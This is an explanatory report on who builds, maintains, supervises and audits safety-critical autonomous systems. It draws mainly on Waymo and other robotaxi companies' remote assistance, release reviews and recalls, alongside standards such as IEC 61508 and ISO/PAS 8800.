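# Staffing and human oversight of safety-critical autonomous systems

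## What work is left for people when a safety-critical system runs itself?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service. An autonomous system senses, decides and acts for long periods without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis fit both definitions, as do crewless ships and some of the software that adjusts power plants and water networks. People still design, test and repair these systems, watch them or answer their requests, deal with their accidents, and check the evidence that they are safe. Many industries have yet to settle how many such people a system needs, what they must know and who answers for their mistakes. Much of the recent evidence comes from road vehicles, because driverless fleets grew quickly in 2025 and 2026 and American legislators began asking about the workers behind them.

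On January 12, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo driverless taxi met a school bus that was loading students on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights on and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required drivers to stop. The car stopped, and its software sent a question to a human remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this account. The board had not yet determined a probable cause when it published the report in March 2026.

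The agent is the only Waymo worker who appears in that account. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, listed many other workers: professional drivers who validate the technology, mechanics, electricians who build and maintain the chargers, construction workers who build the depots, people who prepare the cars for passengers, guards, and facilities managers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) also describes a roadside crew that manually retrieves cars that have stopped and cannot continue. Software engineers belong on the list too. A month before the Austin incident, Waymo had notified the road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, following earlier reports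 of its cars passing school buses in the city.

### Basic terms

Driving conditions that morning in Austin were not difficult in the usual sense: it was daylight, the weather was clear, the road was dry and the speed limit was 35 mph. Conditions like these make up a vehicle's operational design domain, the circumstances in which its makers intend it to work. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and roadways among the possible limits. The term appears in J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation* (2021), an engineering standard best known for its six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Waymo calls its system Level 4. The NTSB explains that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving, but only in specific areas or conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails. A catalogue entry for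 a newer edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), describes Level 4 more briefly, saying that the vehicle drives itself in set conditions and nobody has to take the wheel to keep the risk down.

A safe stop is one form of minimal risk condition, the stable, safer state that a system enters when it cannot continue. For a car, this typically means pulling over to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on seven companies' answers to the senator's letters of February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that an Aurora driverless truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if its remote assistant did not reply. The truck would then be safe, but someone might have to retrieve it. Other industries have no equivalent of pulling over;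 a water utility, for example, cannot halt its supply. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, point out in joint guidance with seven partner agencies that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures.

Their guidance concerns operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. In OT, "safety" usually means functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. If a chemical tank has a sensor that shuts the inlet valve before the tank overflows, functional safety covers the sensor, the logic and the valve, but not the thickness of the tank wall, which also matters for safety. Engineers give a protective function like this one a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably it must work, with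 4 the strictest. A safety case is the wider, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It supports only that use, so a safety case for taxis in one city would not by itself cover freight on a highway at night.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the work of overseeing automatic machinery supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defined it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, in which a computer takes the place of the staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report the results back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the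 manager has to take part.

In the strict sense, the computer must also close a control loop. It acts, measures the result through its own sensors and corrects itself, with only blanket authorization from its supervisor. A driverless car does this many times a second. The looser sense also includes computers that only translate an operator's order into detailed commands, or condense data into a display, with no immediate feedback of their own. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that the two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. A remote agent is in the same position, working from live feeds of the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected.

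The 1984 report breaks the supervisor's job into a cycle of five steps:

1. Plan what the system should do, including its subgoals.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene when the automatic controller needs overriding.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Adjustment during monitoring is almost immediate, an intervention leads to new instructions after a somewhat longer delay, and lessons reach the planning stage slowly. Sheridan and Hennessy also considered which steps matter during starting and stopping, normal running, fault management, and maintenance, and they marked monitoring as relevant to all four phases.

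Waymo has split this cycle among different people and taken much of the monitoring away from them. Waymo states that its agents wait in a pool for the next request rather than continuously watching a vehicle or group of vehicles, and that a typical exchange lasts seconds. Engineers and operations staff do the planning. Learning happens in at least two ways. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained, and its engineers change the software, as they did with the school bus recall. Nobody in this arrangement is a supervisor in the full 1984 sense, so it is risky to apply findings about control-room operators, whose job includes continuous monitoring, directly to remote agents, who mostly don't monitor.

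### Approving, watching and answering

"Human oversight" can mean three different roles. A person may approve each action before it happens. A person may watch while the machine acts, with the power to veto or stop its actions. Or a person may be on call and step in only when the machine signals that it needs help.

CISA and ASD's ACSC make a similar distinction for industrial plants. Where AI only makes recommendations, they advise operators to use the plant's existing process for approving changes, so that nothing happens until someone agrees. Where AI directly influences control, they urge caution, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person must step in. Human factors researchers have studied extensively whether a person who is watching can react in time, and their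 findings are often discouraging.

Someone on call does not have to stay alert to a screen of normal driving, but the weakness of this arrangement is that the software has to recognize when it needs help. In Austin it did, and the human agent gave the wrong answer. If the software had been confidently mistaken about the bus, it would not have sent a request to Michigan, and the agent would have had no chance to notice the mistake.

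Companies mix these positions. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey in March 2026 that its agents suggest or approve driving choices when the vehicle proposes something outside its pre-approved behavior, so approval is needed only for exceptions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the vehicle sends a request. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "human in the loop" for operators who take part in decisions about the plant. The phrase means very little unless the writer also explains what the person can see, when they act and what happens if they do nothing.

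Under J3016, a remote assistant advises the vehicle without controlling it, while a remote driver does the driving from a distance, which SAE does not count as automated driving, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). Waymo, Aurora and the others stress that their software can refuse a remote assistant's bad advice. Markey's office took the school bus incident as evidence against that assurance. One incident cannot show how often the safeguard fails, but it suggests where it is weak. Software can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist. An answer to a factual question is harder to check, because the software sends the question when it is uncertain about the scene.

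### Stages and levels of automation

The three positions describe when a person acts, but not which part of the task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard breakdown, dividing automation into four types of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different level for each.

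In a hypothetical example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a predictive maintenance system for an industrial generator automates some stages of the work more than others. Sensors collect readings automatically, and a model analyzes them with past maintenance records to try to detect a failure 30 days ahead. It then recommends downtime, but the operations team decides when to schedule the work, and maintenance staff repair or replace the parts by hand. Automation is high for gathering and analyzing information, partial for deciding, and absent for acting. The division was almost the reverse in the Austin taxi, which gathered the images, chose to proceed and did the driving. It left a human only one part of the analysis, identifying whether the object ahead was a school bus with its signals on.

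The SAE levels are too coarse to show what work remains for people. They grade how the driving task as a whole is divided between human and machine, so a Level 4 car can still rely on a person in another state to interpret a scene. The four-part scheme has critics too, and in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens, one of its originators, responded to a fellow researcher's doubts about how useful it is to designers. It is still good for identifying the remaining human work, because applying it means specifying who does what at each point. Most importantly for staffing, Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator.

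### Five kinds of work, and why labor moves between them

People still do five kinds of work, including building, maintaining and supervising the system. Building covers design, software, data and testing, as well as depots and chargers. Maintaining covers repairs, cleaning, charging, software updates and checks for model drift, which is a trained model's loss of accuracy as real conditions diverge from its training data. People on duty supervise the system, either by watching it or by waiting for requests.

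Emergency response is one job left for people. Waymo has a separate Event Response Team in the United States that responds to collisions, talks to police and riders, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the curb. Another job is auditing, which means judging whether the system and the organization around it do what their owners claim. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance program. The audit included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centers and a check that the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving.

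These are kinds of work rather than job titles, so the same agent may answer a routine question and call an ambulance an hour later.

Automation moves labor among the five partly because an ordinary job combines several tasks. A taxi driver steers, but also notices a strange noise from the engine, sees that the last passenger left a mess, and phones the police after a collision. When software replaces the driver, it takes over the steering, but the other tasks go to different people. Mechanics have to find the faults that nobody in the car is there to hear. Waymo's remote agents handle requests that include simple checks on whether a car is occupied or clean. The emergency team calls the police.

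The new equipment also creates new work. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that adding AI to an industrial network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that staff must cover these in their safety procedures and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also have to keep an inventory of the AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and audit the results. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so they need ongoing training.

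The people on duty tend to be left with the tasks that are hard to automate. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy gave the example of a nuclear plant, where electronics trigger the engineered safeguards in an extreme emergency because speed matters, while operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely. They reported a common belief at the time that humans were far better than computers in nonroutine situations. The division of work has shifted a great deal since then, but driverless cars still follow the pattern of automating the fast, well-specified tasks first. Waymo's software avoids collisions by itself and sends people questions about odd arrangements of traffic cones.

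It is harder to say whether all this reduces the total amount of human work. McNamara wrote that requests for help per mile have fallen materially as Waymo's software has improved and that staffing will fall too, but all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. Waymo also cites hundreds of job opportunities in the cities it serves, but doesn't say how many drivers the same trips would otherwise have employed. Changes in individual workers' jobs are easier to see. Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as remote assistants, Interiano wrote, and it backs a program in Dallas that teaches diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair.

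## Who builds and maintains the system and its data?

Engineers keep developing an autonomous system after it enters service. People have to design, test and approve an update like the one in Waymo's school bus recall. If part of the system learned its behavior from data, other people have to collect and label that data and watch for model drift.

Companies name and divide these jobs differently. The table shows one workable division, in which each person is responsible for a decision and leaves a record that a colleague or an accident investigator can check.

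| Role | Decision this person owns | Record this person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineer | What the system must do, where it may operate and how its parts share the work | Requirements, interface definitions, operational design domain |
| Safety engineer | Which hazards need a mitigation, and whether the remaining risk meets the target | Hazard log, safety analyses, safety case |
| Control engineer | How the machine carries out a command, within what limits, and how it reaches a safe state | Control logic, limit settings, response-time calculations |
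| Machine-learning engineer | Which model and training method to use, and which candidate to put forward | Development log with the data, settings and scores of each candidate |
| Data engineer | How data travel from the machines into the datasets, and which versions stay frozen | Dataset versions and the origin of each item |
| Data owner | Whether a dataset is fit and lawful for a stated use | Data requirements, permissions, list of known gaps |
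| Labeling lead | What counts as a correct label, and whether a batch passes | Labeling guide, training records, error rates from sample checks |
| Human factors specialist | What information, time and controls a person needs to do their part | Task analysis, results of trials with users |
| Test engineer | Whether the system passed each test | Test plan, pass and fail criteria, results |
| Security engineer | Which weaknesses block a release, and who may change the software | Threat assessment, access records, signed software packages |
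| Field technician | Whether this particular machine is fit to return to service | Repair, calibration and software version records |
| Release authority | Whether, where and how fast a new version enters service | Signed approval and its conditions |

The data owner is accountable for a dataset within the company, regardless of who holds the legal rights to it. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, but the person who builds a component should not decide whether it passes its tests, because people tend to carry their mistaken assumptions into tests of their own work. Field technicians also affect how the software behaves. For example, if a technician remounts a camera at a slightly different angle, the model receives images unlike those it was trained on.

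It is hard to find out how many people do this work. Waymo has published the number of remote agents on duty, but *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of how it approves software, names the groups involved without giving a headcount for any of them. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the development of a road sign detector and describes the labeling staff's training but not their number. Hawkins does note that labeling errors become more likely as the team grows and practice starts to vary. A company that hires more labelers therefore also needs more checking.

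### Responsibility, competence and control of changes

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both treat the organization of people as part of safety work. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a company has to name the people responsible for each safety activity and make sure they know their responsibilities. It also has to assess and document whether each person is competent for that particular task. For example, an engineer with twenty years' experience of brake controllers would still have to show that she can judge a training dataset. The relevant factors include the consequences of a failure, the required safety integrity level (SIL), the novelty of the design and how closely the person's earlier experience matches the new duties.

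The standard controls changes in a similar way. Work on a modification starts only after an authorized person has approved a request. Engineers then analyze what the change could affect, return to the earlier development phase it reaches, and repeat the checks from there. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 follows the same pattern for cars and also calls for a safety manager on each project. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case that the developer must keep valid as the product and its surroundings change.

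As of early December 2026, the latest published edition of IEC 61508 was from 2010. Voting on the general part of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, and *Standards Development*, a web page from The 61508 Association, an industry group, lists publication as expected in early 2027. According to the summary of changes from IEC (2026), the new text has more detailed requirements on competence and sets levels of independence for assurance work, which the later section on auditors covers. It also clarifies how AI fits into the standard's scope, but it adds few requirements for AI and mostly refers readers to outside guidance, so engineers who build learned components will still have to look elsewhere for rules about data.

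### What a learned component adds

Programmers write the behavior of conventional software directly, so an engineer can usually trace a change to the functions it affects, while a learned model gets its behavior from examples. Retraining it on a few thousand new images can unintentionally alter its response to some scenes. Analyzing the change on paper is therefore a weak guide to its effects, and engineers have to control the data and retest widely. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) likewise tells regulators that they cannot judge a model apart from its data and the way it learned.

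For cars, the specific guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets and to analyze them for gaps that could make the system unsafe. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2025), divides that life cycle into collection, annotation, curation and maintenance. Hawkins's example shows what the specification means in practice.

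In one example, engineers derive the requirements for a car's stop-sign detection model from a safety analysis of the vehicle. The analysis sets how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. The engineers divide that by the number of signs the car is likely to encounter over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then allow for braking distance and for the many camera frames in which each sign appears, which gives three requirements. The model must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 meters, report no sign in more than 99% of frames that don't contain one, and locate each sign to within 1.2 meters of its true position.

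Those rates would be far too low for a car that acted on single frames. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. The decision software therefore has to combine frames, which works well only if the errors are largely independent. Fog can obscure a sign in every frame, making the errors dependent, so Hawkins requires the model to keep its performance across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

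The requirements for the data follow from these requirements for the model. Hawkins sorts them into relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and the checks turn up several problems:

- Relevance: the roughly 52,000 images show German roads, while the car is meant for British ones. Staff remove the signs that do not apply in Britain. That leaves open whether some British signs are missing altogether, which would take new images to fix.
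- Accuracy: the box that a labeler draws must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Labelers train on this before they start, and someone checks a random sample of their work.
- Balance: there are too few warnings about particular kinds of wildlife, so the team merges them into a single class. It also discards some of the plentiful speed limit signs. Merging has a cost, because the resulting model cannot tell one animal warning from another.
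- Completeness: images with heavy rain are scarce, so the team generates synthetic ones and checks a sample for realism.

Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations of conditions. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each would take 74,304 images, more than the entire dataset. Some combinations are impossible, and the requirement covers only viable ones, but the data owner in the table above still has to decide which ones matter and record which ones the data lack.

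Developers also have to keep their training and test data apart. Hawkins's team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing and uses them to compare many candidate models. Picking the best of many candidates on one test set favors models that happen to suit that set, so their scores slightly overstate their performance. For the final verification, the team uses another dataset, made by people who took no part in development. They add extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale, which the safety engineer can use as a stated limit.

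Software may do some of this work, such as proposing labels. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on development tools that use AI. For aviation, EASA sensibly suggests that a tool needs formal approval if people rely on its output without fully and independently verifying it, and might not need approval if they do verify it. By this test, an automatic labeler would probably need approval if people checked only a sample of its labels.

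Aviation's own rules for machine learning were mostly still proposals in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications on trustworthy AI, which it intends to support later use of AI in more areas of aviation. In June 2026, it released a new issue of its technical guidance, extended to advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent, and took comments until August 12. ED-324, an industry standard for learned components in aircraft, was also a draft. EUROCAE, the European body developing it, aimed to publish it by the end of December 2026. In the meantime, EASA offers regulators a list of questions to put to applicants. Several concern data: how the developer selected, labeled and protected the datasets, whether they represent real operation, and how the operator will detect drift after deployment.

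When a model's performance drops in service, operators can roll back to an earlier version or narrow the conditions in which the system may work. Rollback suits a fault introduced by an update, but it does little about drift, because the earlier model was trained on even older data. It also requires somebody to have kept the earlier model with its settings and maps.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road slowed for floodwater but then drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The restriction covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

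### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo runs a readiness review before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a brand new area or introduces a new vehicle platform, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, its June 2025 announcement of the paper by Favarò and colleagues. The aim is to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria:

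1. System safety: engineers identify hazards in the hardware, the driving behavior and the operation of the service, and mitigate any cause whose risk exceeds the target.
2. Cybersecurity: staff rate each weakness by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do.
3. Verification and validation: every requirement has measurable tests, and staff assess the risk from any requirement that has not passed.
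4. Collision avoidance testing: the software faces simulated conflicts that other road users start, and engineers compare its results with those of a reference driver.
5. Predicted collision risk: analysts compare the expected crashes per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark.
6. Impeded progress: they also compare improper stops, slowing and stranded cars with target rates.
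7. Rules of the road: engineers translate traffic law into testable requirements and estimate how often the car complies.
8. Vulnerable road users: reviewers examine behavior around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
9. High severity: they check how well the tests cover situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up.
10. Conservative severity estimates: staff rank each bug partly by the worst harm it could plausibly cause.
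11. Risk management: any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation needs its own review, approval and deadline.
12. Field safety: staff watch the service for new sources of harm and can suspend all or part of it.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers test candidate software against a collision avoidance criterion. They run the software through simulated scenarios for the intended operating area, score each scenario for collisions and serious injuries, and add up the results. They also report how the area differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new, so that reviewers can see whether a good score comes from an outdated set of tests.

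Three tiers of people turn these results into a decision. Each method has an owner, who keeps it rigorous, proposes targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reads the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and then the release. It can set conditions on the weather and roads the release covers, how gradually the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive in total, and how those miles are divided among cities. Capping the mileage reduces the harm an error in the predictions can do before anyone finds it.

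Waymo employees conduct the readiness reviews and also write and check the safety case. Separate reviews cover the organization and the car. For example, before a release adds freeways, reviewers check that operations and incident staff can support it. Certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the methods lead the team that writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

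The approvers rely heavily on judgment, weighing all twelve criteria together without formally ranking them or reducing them to a single score. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator is seldom decisive, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. Relying on judgment is reasonable for risks as different as hacking and stranded cars, but the paper omits the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the review is. The criteria do show which questions Waymo asks and who has to answer them.

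### A model update after work zones change

If contractors in one city replaced the wide orange barrels around highway work zones with slim posts, a taxi fleet's perception model trained on barrels could start to miss some lane closures. A real case, Waymo's 2026 freeway recall, went through several of the same stages. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates.

The software doesn't log a closure that it failed to recognize, so somebody first has to detect the problem from other sources, such as the city's list of closures, remote agents, the police or people who review a sample of video. The data engineer should count misses per work zone encountered, because a rate per mile could rise simply because the city had dug up more roads. If the cars miss 4 closures in 1,000 encounters one month and 15 in 1,500 the next, the rate has risen from 0.4% to 1%. In Waymo's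 case, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a Phoenix work zone on April 11, and cars did so five more times on April 19. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20.

The field safety staff can stop the driving before anyone knows the cause of a problem. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of and response to closures. Despite those measures, on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. No collisions or injuries resulted, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

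Next, the systems engineer and the safety engineer identify the faulty part of the system. According to Waymo's filing, the car may have failed to recognize the work zone, wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. New training images help with recognition but do not by themselves correct the priorities. Waymo does not say in the filing whether it retrained a model. In the invented case, the engineers replay the recordings, see that the software never registered the posts, and trace the fault to the perception model. The safety engineer may halt the retraining plan if the evidence points to another component.

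The data engineer then pulls recordings of the new posts from the fleet, along with older scenes of barrels and cones. If most of the new recordings come from dry afternoons at two large sites, the model may learn features of those sites instead of the posts themselves. The data owner compares the collection with the written requirements and can refuse to release it for training until it includes, say, recordings made at night, in rain and at smaller sites.

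Labelers now need a rule for whether a row of the posts counts as one barrier or twenty objects, and for how to label a post that has fallen over. If half the team decides one way and half the other, the model learns from contradictory examples. The labeling lead writes the rule, trains the team, checks a sample of the labels, and may send a batch back.

The machine-learning engineer trains several candidate models and records the data and settings used for each. The engineer keeps the old barrel examples in the training set, because a model trained only on new examples can get worse at the old ones. A candidate that finds more posts but also mistakes fence posts for lane closures would make cars brake for no reason, so the engineer can drop it at this point and record why.

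The test engineer runs the chosen candidate model on recordings from work zones that were not used in training. The data has to be split by site because neighboring frames of the same roadside look almost identical. If some went into training and others into the test, the model would score well by recognizing the place. The test engineer also repeats the older tests, including those for school buses and pedestrians, and tries the full driving software in simulation and on a closed course. A failure at any stage stops the candidate, and the test engineer should not need the development team's permission to record one.

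A human factors specialist and a security engineer may also object before release. Waymo's remedy also allowed for more remote assistance when a car enters a freeway work zone, so the human factors specialist would check that agents can recognize such a zone from the camera feeds and answer in time. This check matters after the wrong answer in Austin. The security engineer confirms that the package sent to the cars is the one that passed the tests, and can block it if it is not.

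The safety engineer updates the safety case, and the release authority decides. At Waymo, the Safety Board reviewed the freeway problem on June 1 and asked for more information on how the cars performed around construction. On June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on June 16. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised an update once a remedy was in place. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25, 37 days after the second restriction, and all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29.

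In the invented case, the release authority first allows the new model on a small part of the fleet and limits those cars' mileage. Field technicians confirm that each car has the right version and that its cameras are still calibrated. Staff compare the rate of missed closures with the prediction that justified the release, a check that Waymo described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). If the rate is higher than predicted, the field safety staff can halt the rollout or return the cars to the old model. The old model still misses the posts, so whoever orders the rollback must also restore the earlier driving restrictions.

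## Who is on duty while vehicles, trains, ships and drones run themselves?

Once a new version is in service, people on shift take over the daily work from the engineers. Their powers depend heavily on the kind of transport. A Waymo car does not have to follow its remote agent's advice, while under the new international code for autonomous ships, a person should be able to override the ship at once.

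### How a robotaxi asks for help

In a Waymo demonstration video from 2024, a remote agent suggests a route to a car, and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. McNamara pointed to this video in his letter to Senator Markey in February 2026, where he also described how a request normally proceeds:

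1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra precaution.
2. Waymo's system matches the question with a free agent who has passed the certification test for that type of request. The agent's account opens only the tools that the certification covers.
3. The car remains in control and keeps working on the question. It usually resolves it before the agent answers.
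4. If an answer does arrive, the car checks it against its current surroundings, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool, and Waymo logs the exchange.

This takes a few seconds, mostly because the agent needs time to look and respond. The signal typically takes only 150 milliseconds each way from the American centers and 250 from those in the Philippines.

Because the car settles most questions by itself, a raw count of remote assistance requests would exaggerate how much it depends on people, as McNamara argued. A better measure is how often a human answer changes what the car does. Markey's letter also asked for that proportion, which Waymo withheld as confidential business information.

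Waymo's agents in the Philippines handle simpler requests, and its most senior assistants, the Event Response Team, handle emergencies. After a collision, an alert should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so they can confirm what happened, but the car should pull over with or without their confirmation.

The response team also has a tool that no other Waymo agent may use. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. There has been less need for it in California since November 17, 2026, when the Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*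 (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, the same kind of problem that led to its recall in June.

### Assistance at seven companies

All seven companies had replied to Markey by the end of March 2026. The table summarizes what Interiano and the other companies' representatives wrote about the authority of their remote staff.

| Company | What a distant person may do | What the vehicle may refuse |
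|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; the response team may also prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Any suggestion, and in particular an unsafe path |
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | Any suggestion that it cannot find a safe way to follow |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the pre-approved behavior | Any suggestion; it can also adjust or delay one |
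| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, or direct the car to move or stop at an emergency scene | Any maneuver with a detected risk, such as an object in the path |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Any input that could create a safety risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Any guidance that conflicts with its surroundings or is unsafe |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the car, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it | Direct control, unless the automated system grants access |

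What staff can see and hear also varies by company. Zoox's software shows them what the vehicle sees and hears, and its planned next action. Motional gives its agents feeds from the outside cameras and sensors but no view or sound from the cabin. Tesla's operators can talk with riders over an audio link. The planned action is probably the most useful of these, because an agent who knows it can tell whether an answer will make the vehicle stop or go.

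Motional disclosed the most about what its agents spend their time on. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. The share fell because the cars had become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These figures are percentages, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

### Tesla's remote driving

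Six of the companies told Markey that their staff cannot drive the vehicles remotely. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote that Tesla's operators can, but only in rare cases and after they have tried everything else. An operator may take over when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, however, Steakley wrote that the car must be stationary before an operator can take direct control. The system also checks the connection quality and the car's health before accepting commands.

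Tesla allows remote driving so that a car stopped on a railroad crossing or across a fire station's driveway can be moved without waiting for a first responder or field technician. A car that can't be driven remotely can block the road until one arrives.

The drawback is that the operator steers by slightly delayed video. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers about 4.4 feet at 10 mph and less than a foot at 2 mph. Low speed limits therefore remove much of the danger, though a person standing beside the car could still be within 4 feet of it.

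Waymo's 2 mph tool is close to the boundary between assistance and remote driving. McNamara wrote that Waymo has no one who can start driving a car remotely, and the tool's speed and steering angles are fixed in advance. But the person using it decides that the car should move and roughly which way. Tesla's "nudge", a command to move a short distance forward or backward at low speed, is similar, and Steakley listed it separately from direct control.

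### Is a remote assistant a driver?

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks every robotaxi company has remote drivers. He made the case against Waymo in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* in February 2026, a day after one of the company's executives testified to a Senate committee. He accepted that Waymo's agents do not have a steering wheel or pedals, but argued that driving also includes recognizing what is on the road. An agent who tells a car the color of a traffic light has done part of the driving, he wrote, and this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

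Waymo had described the agent's information as just one additional input to the car. Koopman answered that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. In modern cars, a computer reads the pedal along with many other signals before it decides how much torque to send to the wheels, yet everyone still regards the person pressing the pedal as the driver. Koopman also objected to the statement that the car is responsible for its own driving, because a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything.

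Koopman suggests that a Waymo car could be described as dropping from SAE Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, then returning to Level 4. At Level 2, a human driver shares the driving task with the system and has to supervise it constantly.

The companies reply that advice and driving are different activities. Interiano cited the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, whose 2023 best practice distinguishes them in the same way as J3016. Nuro told Markey that its software is the vehicle's only driver and operator whenever the vehicle is in driverless mode. Koopman had challenged Waymo to state in writing that its assistants are not drivers. Two weeks later, McNamara came close to doing so in a letter saying that the agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle."

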